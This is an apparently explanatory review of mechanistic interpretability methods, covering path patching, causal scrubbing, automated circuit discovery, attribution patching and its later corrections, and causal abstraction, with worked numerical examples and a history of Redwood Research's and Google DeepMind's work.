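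Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task once they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

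### From single connections to whole hypotheses

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for connections. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), also at Redwood, turned it into a way to test hypotheses about which paths from input to output matter. The researcher feeds the original input to the paths listed in the hypothesis and a different input to all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

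To feed different inputs to different paths, they "treeify" the network, which means copying any component that feeds several others so that each gets its own copy. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, where each layer's output is added to its input, this gives four copies of the input x, one for each path:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that the second layer ignores what the first computes, the researcher changes x₃ and leaves the other three copies unchanged.

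They then measure how far the output moves, average this over many pairs of inputs, and divide by the average movement when every path gets the other input:

proportion explained = 1 − (movement with unimportant paths changed / movement with all paths changed)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the usual account, from Elhage and colleagues, an early head marks "athan" as the token that followed "N". At the next "N", an induction head looks for that mark and copies "athan". An attention head has three inputs: the query (what it looks for), the key (what it matches against) and the value (what it copies). The account specifies where each input comes from, so the researchers tested the three separately and then together in a two-layer model.

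| Input to the induction heads | Usual account | After a first refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refinement let more early heads pass on information about the relevant tokens. The figure for all three together was low because small omissions add up quickly when a researcher tests a whole explanation at once.

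### Causal scrubbing

A list of paths does not specify what any component computes. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues proposed a stricter test that also checks this. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph of variables, such as "is the number of brackets even?", and matches each variable to one component of the network. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing a component's activation with its value on any other input that gives the matching variable the same value should not hurt the network's performance. Components without a match should not matter, so their activations can come from any input.

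The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all in one run:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and has a match in the hypothesis, pick a random input that agrees with the reference input on the matching variable.
3. For all the unmatched components that feed into it, use their activations on one random input.
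4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each matched component, using its newly chosen input as the reference, until the process reaches the bottom of the network.

The researcher then computes the scrubbed network's loss, its error measured against the correct answer for the original reference input, and averages over many runs. To put the result on a scale, Redwood compared it with the loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random:

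loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

Suppose a network receives two bits and always outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Component A copies the first bit, component B copies the second, and the output combines them. If a researcher wrongly believes that only A matters, scrubbing keeps A's value and replaces B's with the value B takes on a random input.

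| Input | Correct answer | Answer after scrubbing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Always 0 | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Always 0 | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 half the time | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 half the time | 50% |

The average error rate is 25%. With shuffled answers it would be 37.5%, so the hypothesis recovers (37.5 − 25) / 37.5, or one third. A researcher who matched A to the first bit and B to the second would recover 100%.

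### Brackets and induction

Redwood tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer trained to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers had already worked out by hand a hypothesis that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has as many open as closed ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When they added detail about how the first two heads get their information, the test recovered 88% of the loss. Adding detail about the third head instead recovered 84%. Adding both recovered 72%, in a test that mixed up to 51 inputs in one run.

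Even 72% is less impressive than it looks, because the scrubbed loss of 1.22 was worse than a constant guess would have achieved. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true share in the data, would have had a loss of 0.57. The shuffled loss was as high as 4.30 because confident wrong answers are penalised heavily. Redwood's researchers still thought the explanation meaningful, since the scrubbed model was being penalised for its confidence as well as its mistakes.

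The usual account of induction recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised it to let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens and take in more information from the first layer, and they treated three early heads as copying the current token. These changes raised the figure to 86% in the main post and 89% in the more detailed *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The results are not directly comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which look weaker, because the scrubbing study compared average losses only on text where induction was likely to help, whereas the path patching study measured the change on each token of ordinary text.

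### Objections and replies

Comparing averages can make a poor explanation score well, because inputs where scrubbing helps cancel out inputs where it hurts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues credited this point to Scheurer and colleagues and avoided the problem by taking the absolute difference on each input before averaging. They also described cases where cancellation is useful, such as balanced pairs of questions about which animal is bigger or smaller, where it removes the effect of a model's general preference for common words.

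Some wrong hypotheses pass for other reasons. If the toy network saw only the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, a researcher could claim that B carries the first bit and still recover 100%, because the two bits never differ. Correlation can hide errors even when it is only partial. In the bracket model, a hypothesis that left out the check for an opening bracket still recovered 88%, compared with 93% when the researchers included it, and the lower figure didn't show what was missing. Redwood also warned that a hypothesis can look better if it ignores components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers.

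Redwood replied that any explanation stands only until someone finds a better argument against it. The researchers suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, so that omissions would show up. This seems reasonable in principle, but it adds another search to a method that was already slow. Causal scrubbing follows each path separately, and a researcher familiar with Redwood's work agreed in the comments on the post that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

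Another early commenter worried that the method set too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit, and wondered whether it could help people find circuits as well as check them. A full scrub must start from a stated hypothesis, but Redwood's researchers advised starting with a very broad one and adding detail while watching the score. They had also found it fairly easy to search for circuits by resampling each component, keeping those that mattered most, and then moving on to the components that feed into them.

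Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues developed at about the same time, also matches a network to a simpler graph. Its tests include swaps that should change the network's answer, and check that it changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that scrubbing also differs from most circuit tests by intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit.

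Researchers disagree about which method is strictest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks full causal abstraction as the most stringent, followed by locally consistent abstractions, with causal scrubbing the most permissive. But Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the same three methods in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. If so, no single ranking holds for every hypothesis, and careful researchers have reason to use more than one method.

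### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues had chosen by hand which connections to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Arthur Conmy had worked on the indirect-object study, and his coauthor Adrià Garriga-Alonso, by then at the nonprofit FAR AI, had worked on causal scrubbing. Some of the work took place at Redwood, and the team also included members at University College London and Cambridge.

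Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with every connection in place and works back from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection in turn with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted. The remaining connections form the circuit.

The researchers tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of them in the published circuit, and recovered all five of the circuit's component types.

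The method was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers whose algorithms the researchers knew exactly, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect-object task, it did worse when it judged each connection by the logit difference, even though Wang and colleagues had used that measure. In one case, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. People also still had to work out what each component does, which is the part of an explanation that causal scrubbing was designed to check.

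### Redwood changes direction

The causal scrubbing post ended with the expectation that the method would be a big part of Redwood's future interpretability work. Redwood also tried to bring in other researchers through REMIX, a mechanistic interpretability programme it ran in Berkeley. Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the post, advertised the programme.

Within months, Redwood had given up interpretability. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both the indirect-object and causal scrubbing work, gave his personal explanation in a later review on the same page. He said causal scrubbing's main contribution was its negative results. Widely accepted accounts, such as the one for induction, turned out to leave out a lot. The indirect-object circuit did no better, and Shlegeris called Redwood's results on that task mediocre. Variengien had scrubbed the circuit with every MLP working normally.

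Shlegeris had earlier written of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." By the time of the review, Shlegeris doubted that anyone could produce a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and wished that Redwood had never tried. Shlegeris argued that researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by whether they help with a practical task.

That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which covered two very small models and one task in GPT-2 Small. But few people have tried to prove it wrong by scrubbing larger models. Shlegeris suggested that the method is awkward to implement, that it makes explanations look bad, and that the field cares too little about checking them. A respondent listed some later uses, including one on models that do modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well, but agreed that poor scores had put people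 off.

### What other researchers kept

Among the AI labs, OpenAI seems to have come closest to a full causal scrubbing test. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections and its role is easier to see. They say they drew heavily on causal scrubbing, but that their circuits do not fully meet its standard.

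They divide that standard into two requirements. The first is that activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable, which held for some tasks but far from all. The second is that the circuit should still work when components outside it take values from any training text. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so the researchers set those components to their average instead. On the scale of adoption, this is causal scrubbing in altered form. The results also somewhat support Shlegeris's pessimism, since these models fell short of the standard even though they were built to be easy to explain.

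Redwood had argued that replacing activations with their averages puts a model into unnatural states, affects its performance unpredictably, and hides variation that it may need. Gao and colleagues replied that an unnatural state should usually make a circuit look worse, so a good score is still informative. To guard against hidden variation, they also removed the circuit from the full model and confirmed that performance collapsed.

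They had their own objection to patching between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching gave better scores in their early experiments, but the circuits were less satisfying. They still used patching by hand to check what individual components do.

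*Unboxing the Black Box* still lists path patching among the main patching methods in 2025. Like Redwood's method, the newer tools it describes focus on connections, but they estimate the importance of every connection from gradients instead of requiring a separate run for each one.

The indirect-object task itself may be Redwood's most widely used contribution. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and a published circuit is available for comparison. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the circuit to study AI systems that do interpretability research. It includes a description of the circuit, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, that wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

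Researchers also kept using resampling ablation, although Redwood does not deserve sole credit for it. *Causal Abstraction* treats it as a kind of interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues were already using in 2020. Redwood gave researchers a reason to prefer it to replacing activations with zeros or averages, and Conmy and colleagues repeated that argument when they made it the default in ACDC. But OpenAI chose averages, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that researchers still frequently set a single head to zero and treat any drop in performance as evidence of what the head does.

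## Publication record: attribution patching from Anthropic to the other labs

Attribution patching, which estimates the results of a full set of patches at once, began at Anthropic and was published on a personal website. University and independent researchers then extended it, while a team at Google DeepMind tested it and fixed flaws in it.

Nanda worked on attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Chris Olah, then on the company's interpretability team, had suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Nanda gave much of the credit to Olah and three others on the team, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda tidied up the work and published it with code in a post that later papers date to 2022 or 2023. Nanda described the project as incomplete and invited others to take it up, especially to look for important components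 that the method misses.

### One gradient for every component

Take the corrupted run and treat the logit difference as a function f of one activation, with the rest of the input held fixed. Activation patching measures f(clean) − f(corrupted) by running the model again. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives almost the same answer:

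f(clean) ≈ f(corrupted) + (clean − corrupted) · gradient

patch effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. Suppose a head outputs (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean one. If each unit of the first entry adds 0.5 to the logit difference and each unit of the second subtracts 0.2, the estimated effect of the patch is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2 logits. (These numbers are invented.)

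The gradients take little compute because they come from backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much the output would change if each value along the way changed slightly. Training uses the gradients for the weights, while attribution patching uses those for the activations. The formula therefore needs only one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt to cover every head and neuron at every position.

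A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure costs about as much as four forward passes. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated the saving as:

1,200 heads × 100 tokens ÷ 4 = 30,000 times

Nanda conceded that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then look at separate positions only for the heads that matter. But the gap grows with larger models and smaller components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, counted 2.7 billion possible patches for the neurons of Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron patched separately at each token.

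Unlike the effects of real patches, the estimates also add up within a layer. A layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores do not add up across layers, because changing a head in layer 7 can alter a head in layer 8.

Nanda used the same property to estimate path patching. The residual stream is a sum, so a change in one component's output passes unaltered into the input of a later one:

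connection effect ≈ (sender's clean output − sender's corrupted output) · gradient at the receiver's input

GPT-2 XL has 705,000 pairs of attention heads in different layers, and in each pair the earlier head's output can feed into the later head's query, key or value. Testing every connection by path patching would take far more compute than testing every head, but the attribution patching formula requires only a multiplication per connection.

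### Gradients and activations before 2022

Kramár and colleagues trace the formula to earlier work on pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing the parts that matter least. Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017 used the same kind of expansion to decide what to remove from convolutional networks, then the usual type for images. Michel and colleagues did something similar for attention heads in 2019. Removing a part means setting its activation to zero, so the estimated effect is minus the activation times the gradient.

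Interpretability researchers had also done related work. Nanda cites *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which applied attribution methods to the hidden activations of image models, and integrated gradients, a 2017 method for explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs. But Nanda had not found anyone using gradients to approximate a patch between two closely matched prompts. Nanda therefore made a narrow contribution, taking the replacement value from a second prompt instead of zero and comparing the estimates with real patches.

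### Where a straight line goes wrong

Nanda tested the estimates in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. They were close to the real effects for most layers and for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

The trouble with the residual stream comes largely from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Kramár and colleagues study this with a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If a patch changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the true output is (0, 1). But making the starting vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the output, because the rescaling undoes it. The gradient therefore doesn't capture the loss of the old direction, and the estimate is (1, 1).

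Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant, which gives the exact answer here. In the toy model, treating it as a constant always helps if the patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees without lengthening it along its old direction, but it often makes the result worse for smaller turns. Patching one head usually turns the stream only a little, so the problem mostly affects large patches.

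A more serious failure occurs inside attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. The estimate uses only the curve's slope at the starting point.

| Score before and after | Weight before and after | True change | Linear estimate |
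|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.002 to 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.50 to 0.998 | 0.498 | 1.50 |

When the attention score goes from −6 to 6, the head switches from ignoring a token to attending to almost nothing else, yet the estimated effect is close to zero. Starting from 0 gives an estimate about three times too large. Overestimates are less of a problem because researchers who check the components with the largest estimated effects using real patches will soon find the mistake, but they don't check components that seem to do nothing.

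Nanda therefore recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing them by other means, such as causal scrubbing. Nanda also argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. For example, restoring only one input to an AND gate shows no effect under either method. But this argument does not apply to the flat ends of the sigmoid, where activation patching would show the full change of 0.995.

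### Google DeepMind's repairs

János Kramár, Tom Lieberum, Rohin Shah and Nanda, who had by then joined Google DeepMind, developed AtP\*, a version of the method meant to miss fewer important components. It estimates the effect of copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, the reverse of Nanda's original direction, so it uses gradients from the clean run.

Their first change deals with the sigmoid. When they swap a query or a key, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. If each unit of attention weight adds 2 to the logit difference and a score goes from −6 to 6, the original method estimates an effect of about 0.06, while the repaired one estimates 1.99.

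Doing this separately for every key would be slow, because changing one key changes all the attention weights of every later token. But the weights on the other keys stay in the same proportions to each other, and using this fact makes the work grow with the square of the prompt's length instead of its cube. Correcting every query and key in the model then takes less compute than two forward passes.

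The other change deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 10 to the logit difference, which causes a later layer to subtract 9, so the true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the head drops far down the ranking.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. They call this GradDrop. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the layer that responds would give 10, blocking the head's own layer would give 0, and blocking any of the other ten would give 0.1. They add up the absolute values and divide by one less than the number of layers:

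(10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 11 = 1.0

The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the head now ranks far higher. In Pythia 12B, an open model, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects the original method had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have a different explanation.

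After computing the estimates, the researchers actually patch the components, starting from the top of the list, and drop those whose effects were overestimated. To look for large effects they missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effects of groups with and without a given component. A large missed effect would make the two averages differ. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at 99% confidence for example, on the size of any effect the search could have missed. The limit assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up, which is doubtful where backup heads take over from damaged ones.

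### How well AtP\* worked

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. AtP\* performed best, followed by the original attribution patching. Both outperformed patching components in random order, patching random groups, and patching fixed blocks and then searching inside the blocks that mattered.

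The prompts included a question about which country a city is in, the familiar choice between names, and two unrelated ordinary texts. The estimates were only somewhat less useful for the unrelated texts, even though these differed in more than one detail. This matters because carefully matched prompts take a lot of work to write.

GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another. For neurons in that setting, they recommend the original method without either repair. They also say that AtP\* does not help people who patch whole layers on short prompts, because ordinary patching is already fast enough. A university group studying layers in GPT-2 would therefore have had little reason to switch.

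The study tested whether the methods find the most important components, so its results are limited evidence of how accurate the scores are. AtP\* also performed noticeably worse on the name task when the researchers measured the true effects by copying clean activations into the corrupted run, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

The size of Chinchilla motivated the work, but all the reported experiments used models from outside Google. The lab used a modified form of attribution patching, but this is not evidence that it routinely used the method on its own models.

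### From components to connections

Working outside the labs, Syed, Rager and Conmy had already turned Nanda's formula for connections into a method for finding whole circuits. They called it edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland, and Can Rager and Arthur Conmy were independent. The work grew out of a hackathon at ARENA, an interpretability training course, and they thanked Nanda and Kramár for discussion and suggestions.

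Syed and colleagues' algorithm, edge attribution patching, scores every connection with the formula and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. Conmy's earlier algorithm, ACDC, needed a separate run for each connection it tested. Syed and colleagues compared the two on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching was better at ranking the known connections above the others on two tasks, and ACDC was better on the third.

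This is odd, because the faster method approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. Syed and colleagues tested whether the approximation was just extremely accurate, using a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects, and a typical real effect was about half its estimate.

Edge attribution patching probably did well because the comparison required only a rough ranking. On the name task, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores above 0.25 or below -0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits used as the answer key were imperfect. They suggested using edge attribution patching to discard most connections and ACDC to examine the rest. This combination worked better on the Python task than edge attribution patching alone.

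Syed and colleagues also found that attribution patching does not work with the KL divergence, the measure ACDC recommended. The KL divergence is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and positive otherwise, so an unmodified run is at its minimum. The slope there is zero in every direction, which gives every connection a score of zero. They had to use measures such as the logit difference instead.

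### Averaging the gradient

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Michael Hanna and colleagues, shows why matching a known circuit is a weak test. On the name task, the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the known components had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it recovered none of the full model's performance. On the task of completing a range of years, faithfulness was 51%.

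On subject-verb agreement, the circuit found by edge attribution patching shared many connections with one found by activation patching but performed much worse. Hanna and colleagues think this was because it lacked a single connection, from the model's inputs to the first MLP. The largest errors that Syed and colleagues examined also came from connections that start at the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. Nanda had expected problems with these embeddings, because words are discrete and a point halfway between the vectors for "John" and "Mary" may not represent anything meaningful.

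Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem by combining edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their method averages the slope at several points along the path between the two inputs, instead of using only the slope at one end. For the sigmoid whose input goes from −6 to 6, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 1.00, close to the true change of 0.995. The method needs an extra backward pass for each point. On subject-verb agreement, the new circuits were much more faithful at a size where the old ones performed poorly.

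Attribution patching also spread to sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks, Rager and colleagues, builds circuits out of features instead of heads and neurons. David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on causal tracing, co-wrote it, so by then the work that started at Anthropic had merged with the academic work. OpenAI researchers have since used attribution on such features too.

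Features usually outnumber neurons, so patching them all could take even longer. But Kramár and colleagues point out that most features are inactive at any moment, and patching an inactive feature usually does nothing. In some of Anthropic's early autoencoders, only 10 to 20 features were active per token in a layer with about 500 neurons. With so few candidates, a researcher could sometimes patch each one instead of approximating its effect. Whether that remains possible in the largest models depends on how sparse their features are.

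### Two approximations, two circuits

In *RelP* (2025), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Oliver Eberle, Ashkan Khakzar and Nanda kept the difference between the two activations but replaced the gradient using layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output among the values in the previous layer, then divides those shares among the values in the layer before that, keeping the total constant. Relevance patching still needs only one backward pass.

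The researchers tested the new method on 100 prompts from the name task in eight models, from Pythia 70M to Qwen2 7B. It agreed with activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. These gains address the main weaknesses of attribution patching, which were in the residual stream and the first MLP.

The improved methods match patching more closely, but their results still differ from each other. Li and Subramani ran relevance patching and the integrated-gradients method on the same examples, and the two rankings of heads and MLPs had an average correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Circuits from the integrated-gradients method for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

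The choice of approximation therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, partly because the methods tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma 2 models that Li and Subramani studied, the circuits from integrated gradients consisted almost entirely of MLPs. A circuit found with only one of these methods may reflect the method as much as the model.

### Estimating the error

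Two studies from 2026 try to predict how wrong an estimate is. Luyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Jialu Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked on both. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope itself changes:

patch effect ≈ δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Writing out H for a large model would be impractical, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute.

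One correction may not be enough. For the sigmoid, it raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate is 0.99.

They measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across the model.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
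|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia 410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Errors on factual recall were between 32% and 64% across the models, even after five steps. The method works very well on the task that interpretability researchers have studied most, but much less well on factual recall, the task Meng and colleagues were interested in.

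Integrated gradients gave similar accuracy on most of the smaller models. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days per task on one GPU, which they call infeasible. Their estimate is for a version that treats each head separately, and the version by Hanna and colleagues needs much less compute because it handles all components together.

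Zhang and Wang also propose a test for unreliable estimates that requires no real patching. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate and flags any ratio above 0.3. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its ratio was 1.32, and correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th. The test also produces many false alarms. On Pythia 410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that wrong.

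Zhang and Wang criticise earlier repairs, including AtP\*, for considering only the curvature next to the patched component. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to this local curvature. Their objection is fair to methods that correct attention weights alone, but less fair to GradDrop, which changes how the gradient passes through later layers. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works with components of a different size, so the results do not show which method finds more of the important components.

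The other study, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses real patches to correct the estimates. It found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so patching a small sample of components reveals the typical error, and adding that error to the other estimates improves them. Kramár and colleagues had used real patches only to check the components they patched. On neurons in Gemma 2 9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

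Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues studied factual recall in two Qwen models. They measured the errors in attention heads' estimated effects on some prompts and used them to correct the heads' average estimated effects on others, which cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79%. Because the measurements take time, they expect the correction to be worthwhile only for large analyses, which may need to cover a few thousand prompts or more.

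### Attribution patching as a ready-made tool

Most people who use attribution patching apply it without trying to improve it. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used it to decide where to intervene in smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Constantin Venhoff was at Oxford and Iván Arcuschin at the University of Buenos Aires, and Conmy and Nanda were coauthors. The paper introduces attribution patching in a paragraph, as an efficient approximation that researchers often use, before applying it.

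They wanted to control habits such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. For each layer, they computed a direction that distinguished sentences with the habit from the model's reasoning in general. They then used the gradient to estimate how much adding that direction would change the next word. In the model based on Llama 8B, they chose layer 12 for all four habits they examined. They ignored high estimates in the earliest layers, where the directions mostly reflected particular words.

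Venhoff and colleagues patched the residual stream, where Nanda had found the approximation least reliable. But they tested the chosen directions by steering the models on 50 new problems, and backtracking became more common when they added the backtracking direction and less common when they subtracted it. Their result therefore requires only that attribution patching found a layer where steering works, not that its scores were accurate.

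## Theory: causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

A patching score measures how much a component affects an answer, but the researcher still has to work out what the component computes. In causal abstraction, researchers write their guess as a simple algorithm and check whether swapping activations has the effects the algorithm predicts. Atticus Geiger, the linguist Christopher Potts, the philosopher Thomas Icard and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks, largely at Stanford. The theory comes from research on causality, and other scientists have applied it to weather patterns, epidemics and the human brain.

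### An algorithm that predicts the result of a swap

A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. To intervene, a researcher fixes the value of one variable and uses the mechanisms to compute the rest. Algorithms and neural networks both fit this definition. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms.

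An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

To test this, the researcher needs an alignment, which matches each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations and translates those activations into the variable's value. For example, the researcher might suspect that one hidden neuron holds S.

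The researcher picks a base input, (1, 3, 5), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally gives 9 for the base and 15 for the source. Replacing the base's value of S, 4, with the source's value, 9, makes the algorithm give 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run. This is ordinary activation patching, which Geiger's group calls an interchange intervention, but the algorithm now provides an exact prediction. If the neuron represents S, the network should also output 14. Other hypotheses about the neuron predict different outputs.

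| What the neuron holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| y | 11 |
| x, or y + z | 12 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

Two hypotheses predict 12, so this pair of inputs can't tell them apart. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction / all swaps tested

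A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may reach its answers in some other way. For a perfect match, the theory requires that two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network and translate its state into the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm:

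translate(network on x, with intervention i) = algorithm on translate(x), with intervention translate(i)

If this holds for every input and every intervention the alignment covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely meet this standard, so researchers rely on the IIA.

### When two variables share the same neurons

Early studies matched each variable to its own group of neurons. There were far too many possible groups to test, so Geiger and colleagues used probes and attribution methods to choose promising ones. The more basic problem was that one neuron can help represent several variables.

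Suppose an algorithm has two variables, a and b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. The base input has a = 1 and b = 2, and the source input has a = 4 and b = 5.

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Source | 9 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Base after swapping the first neuron | 9 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Base after swapping along (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

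Swapping the first neuron changes both variables, while swapping the second changes nothing because its value is −1 in both runs. A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the network has no separate place for the variable a.

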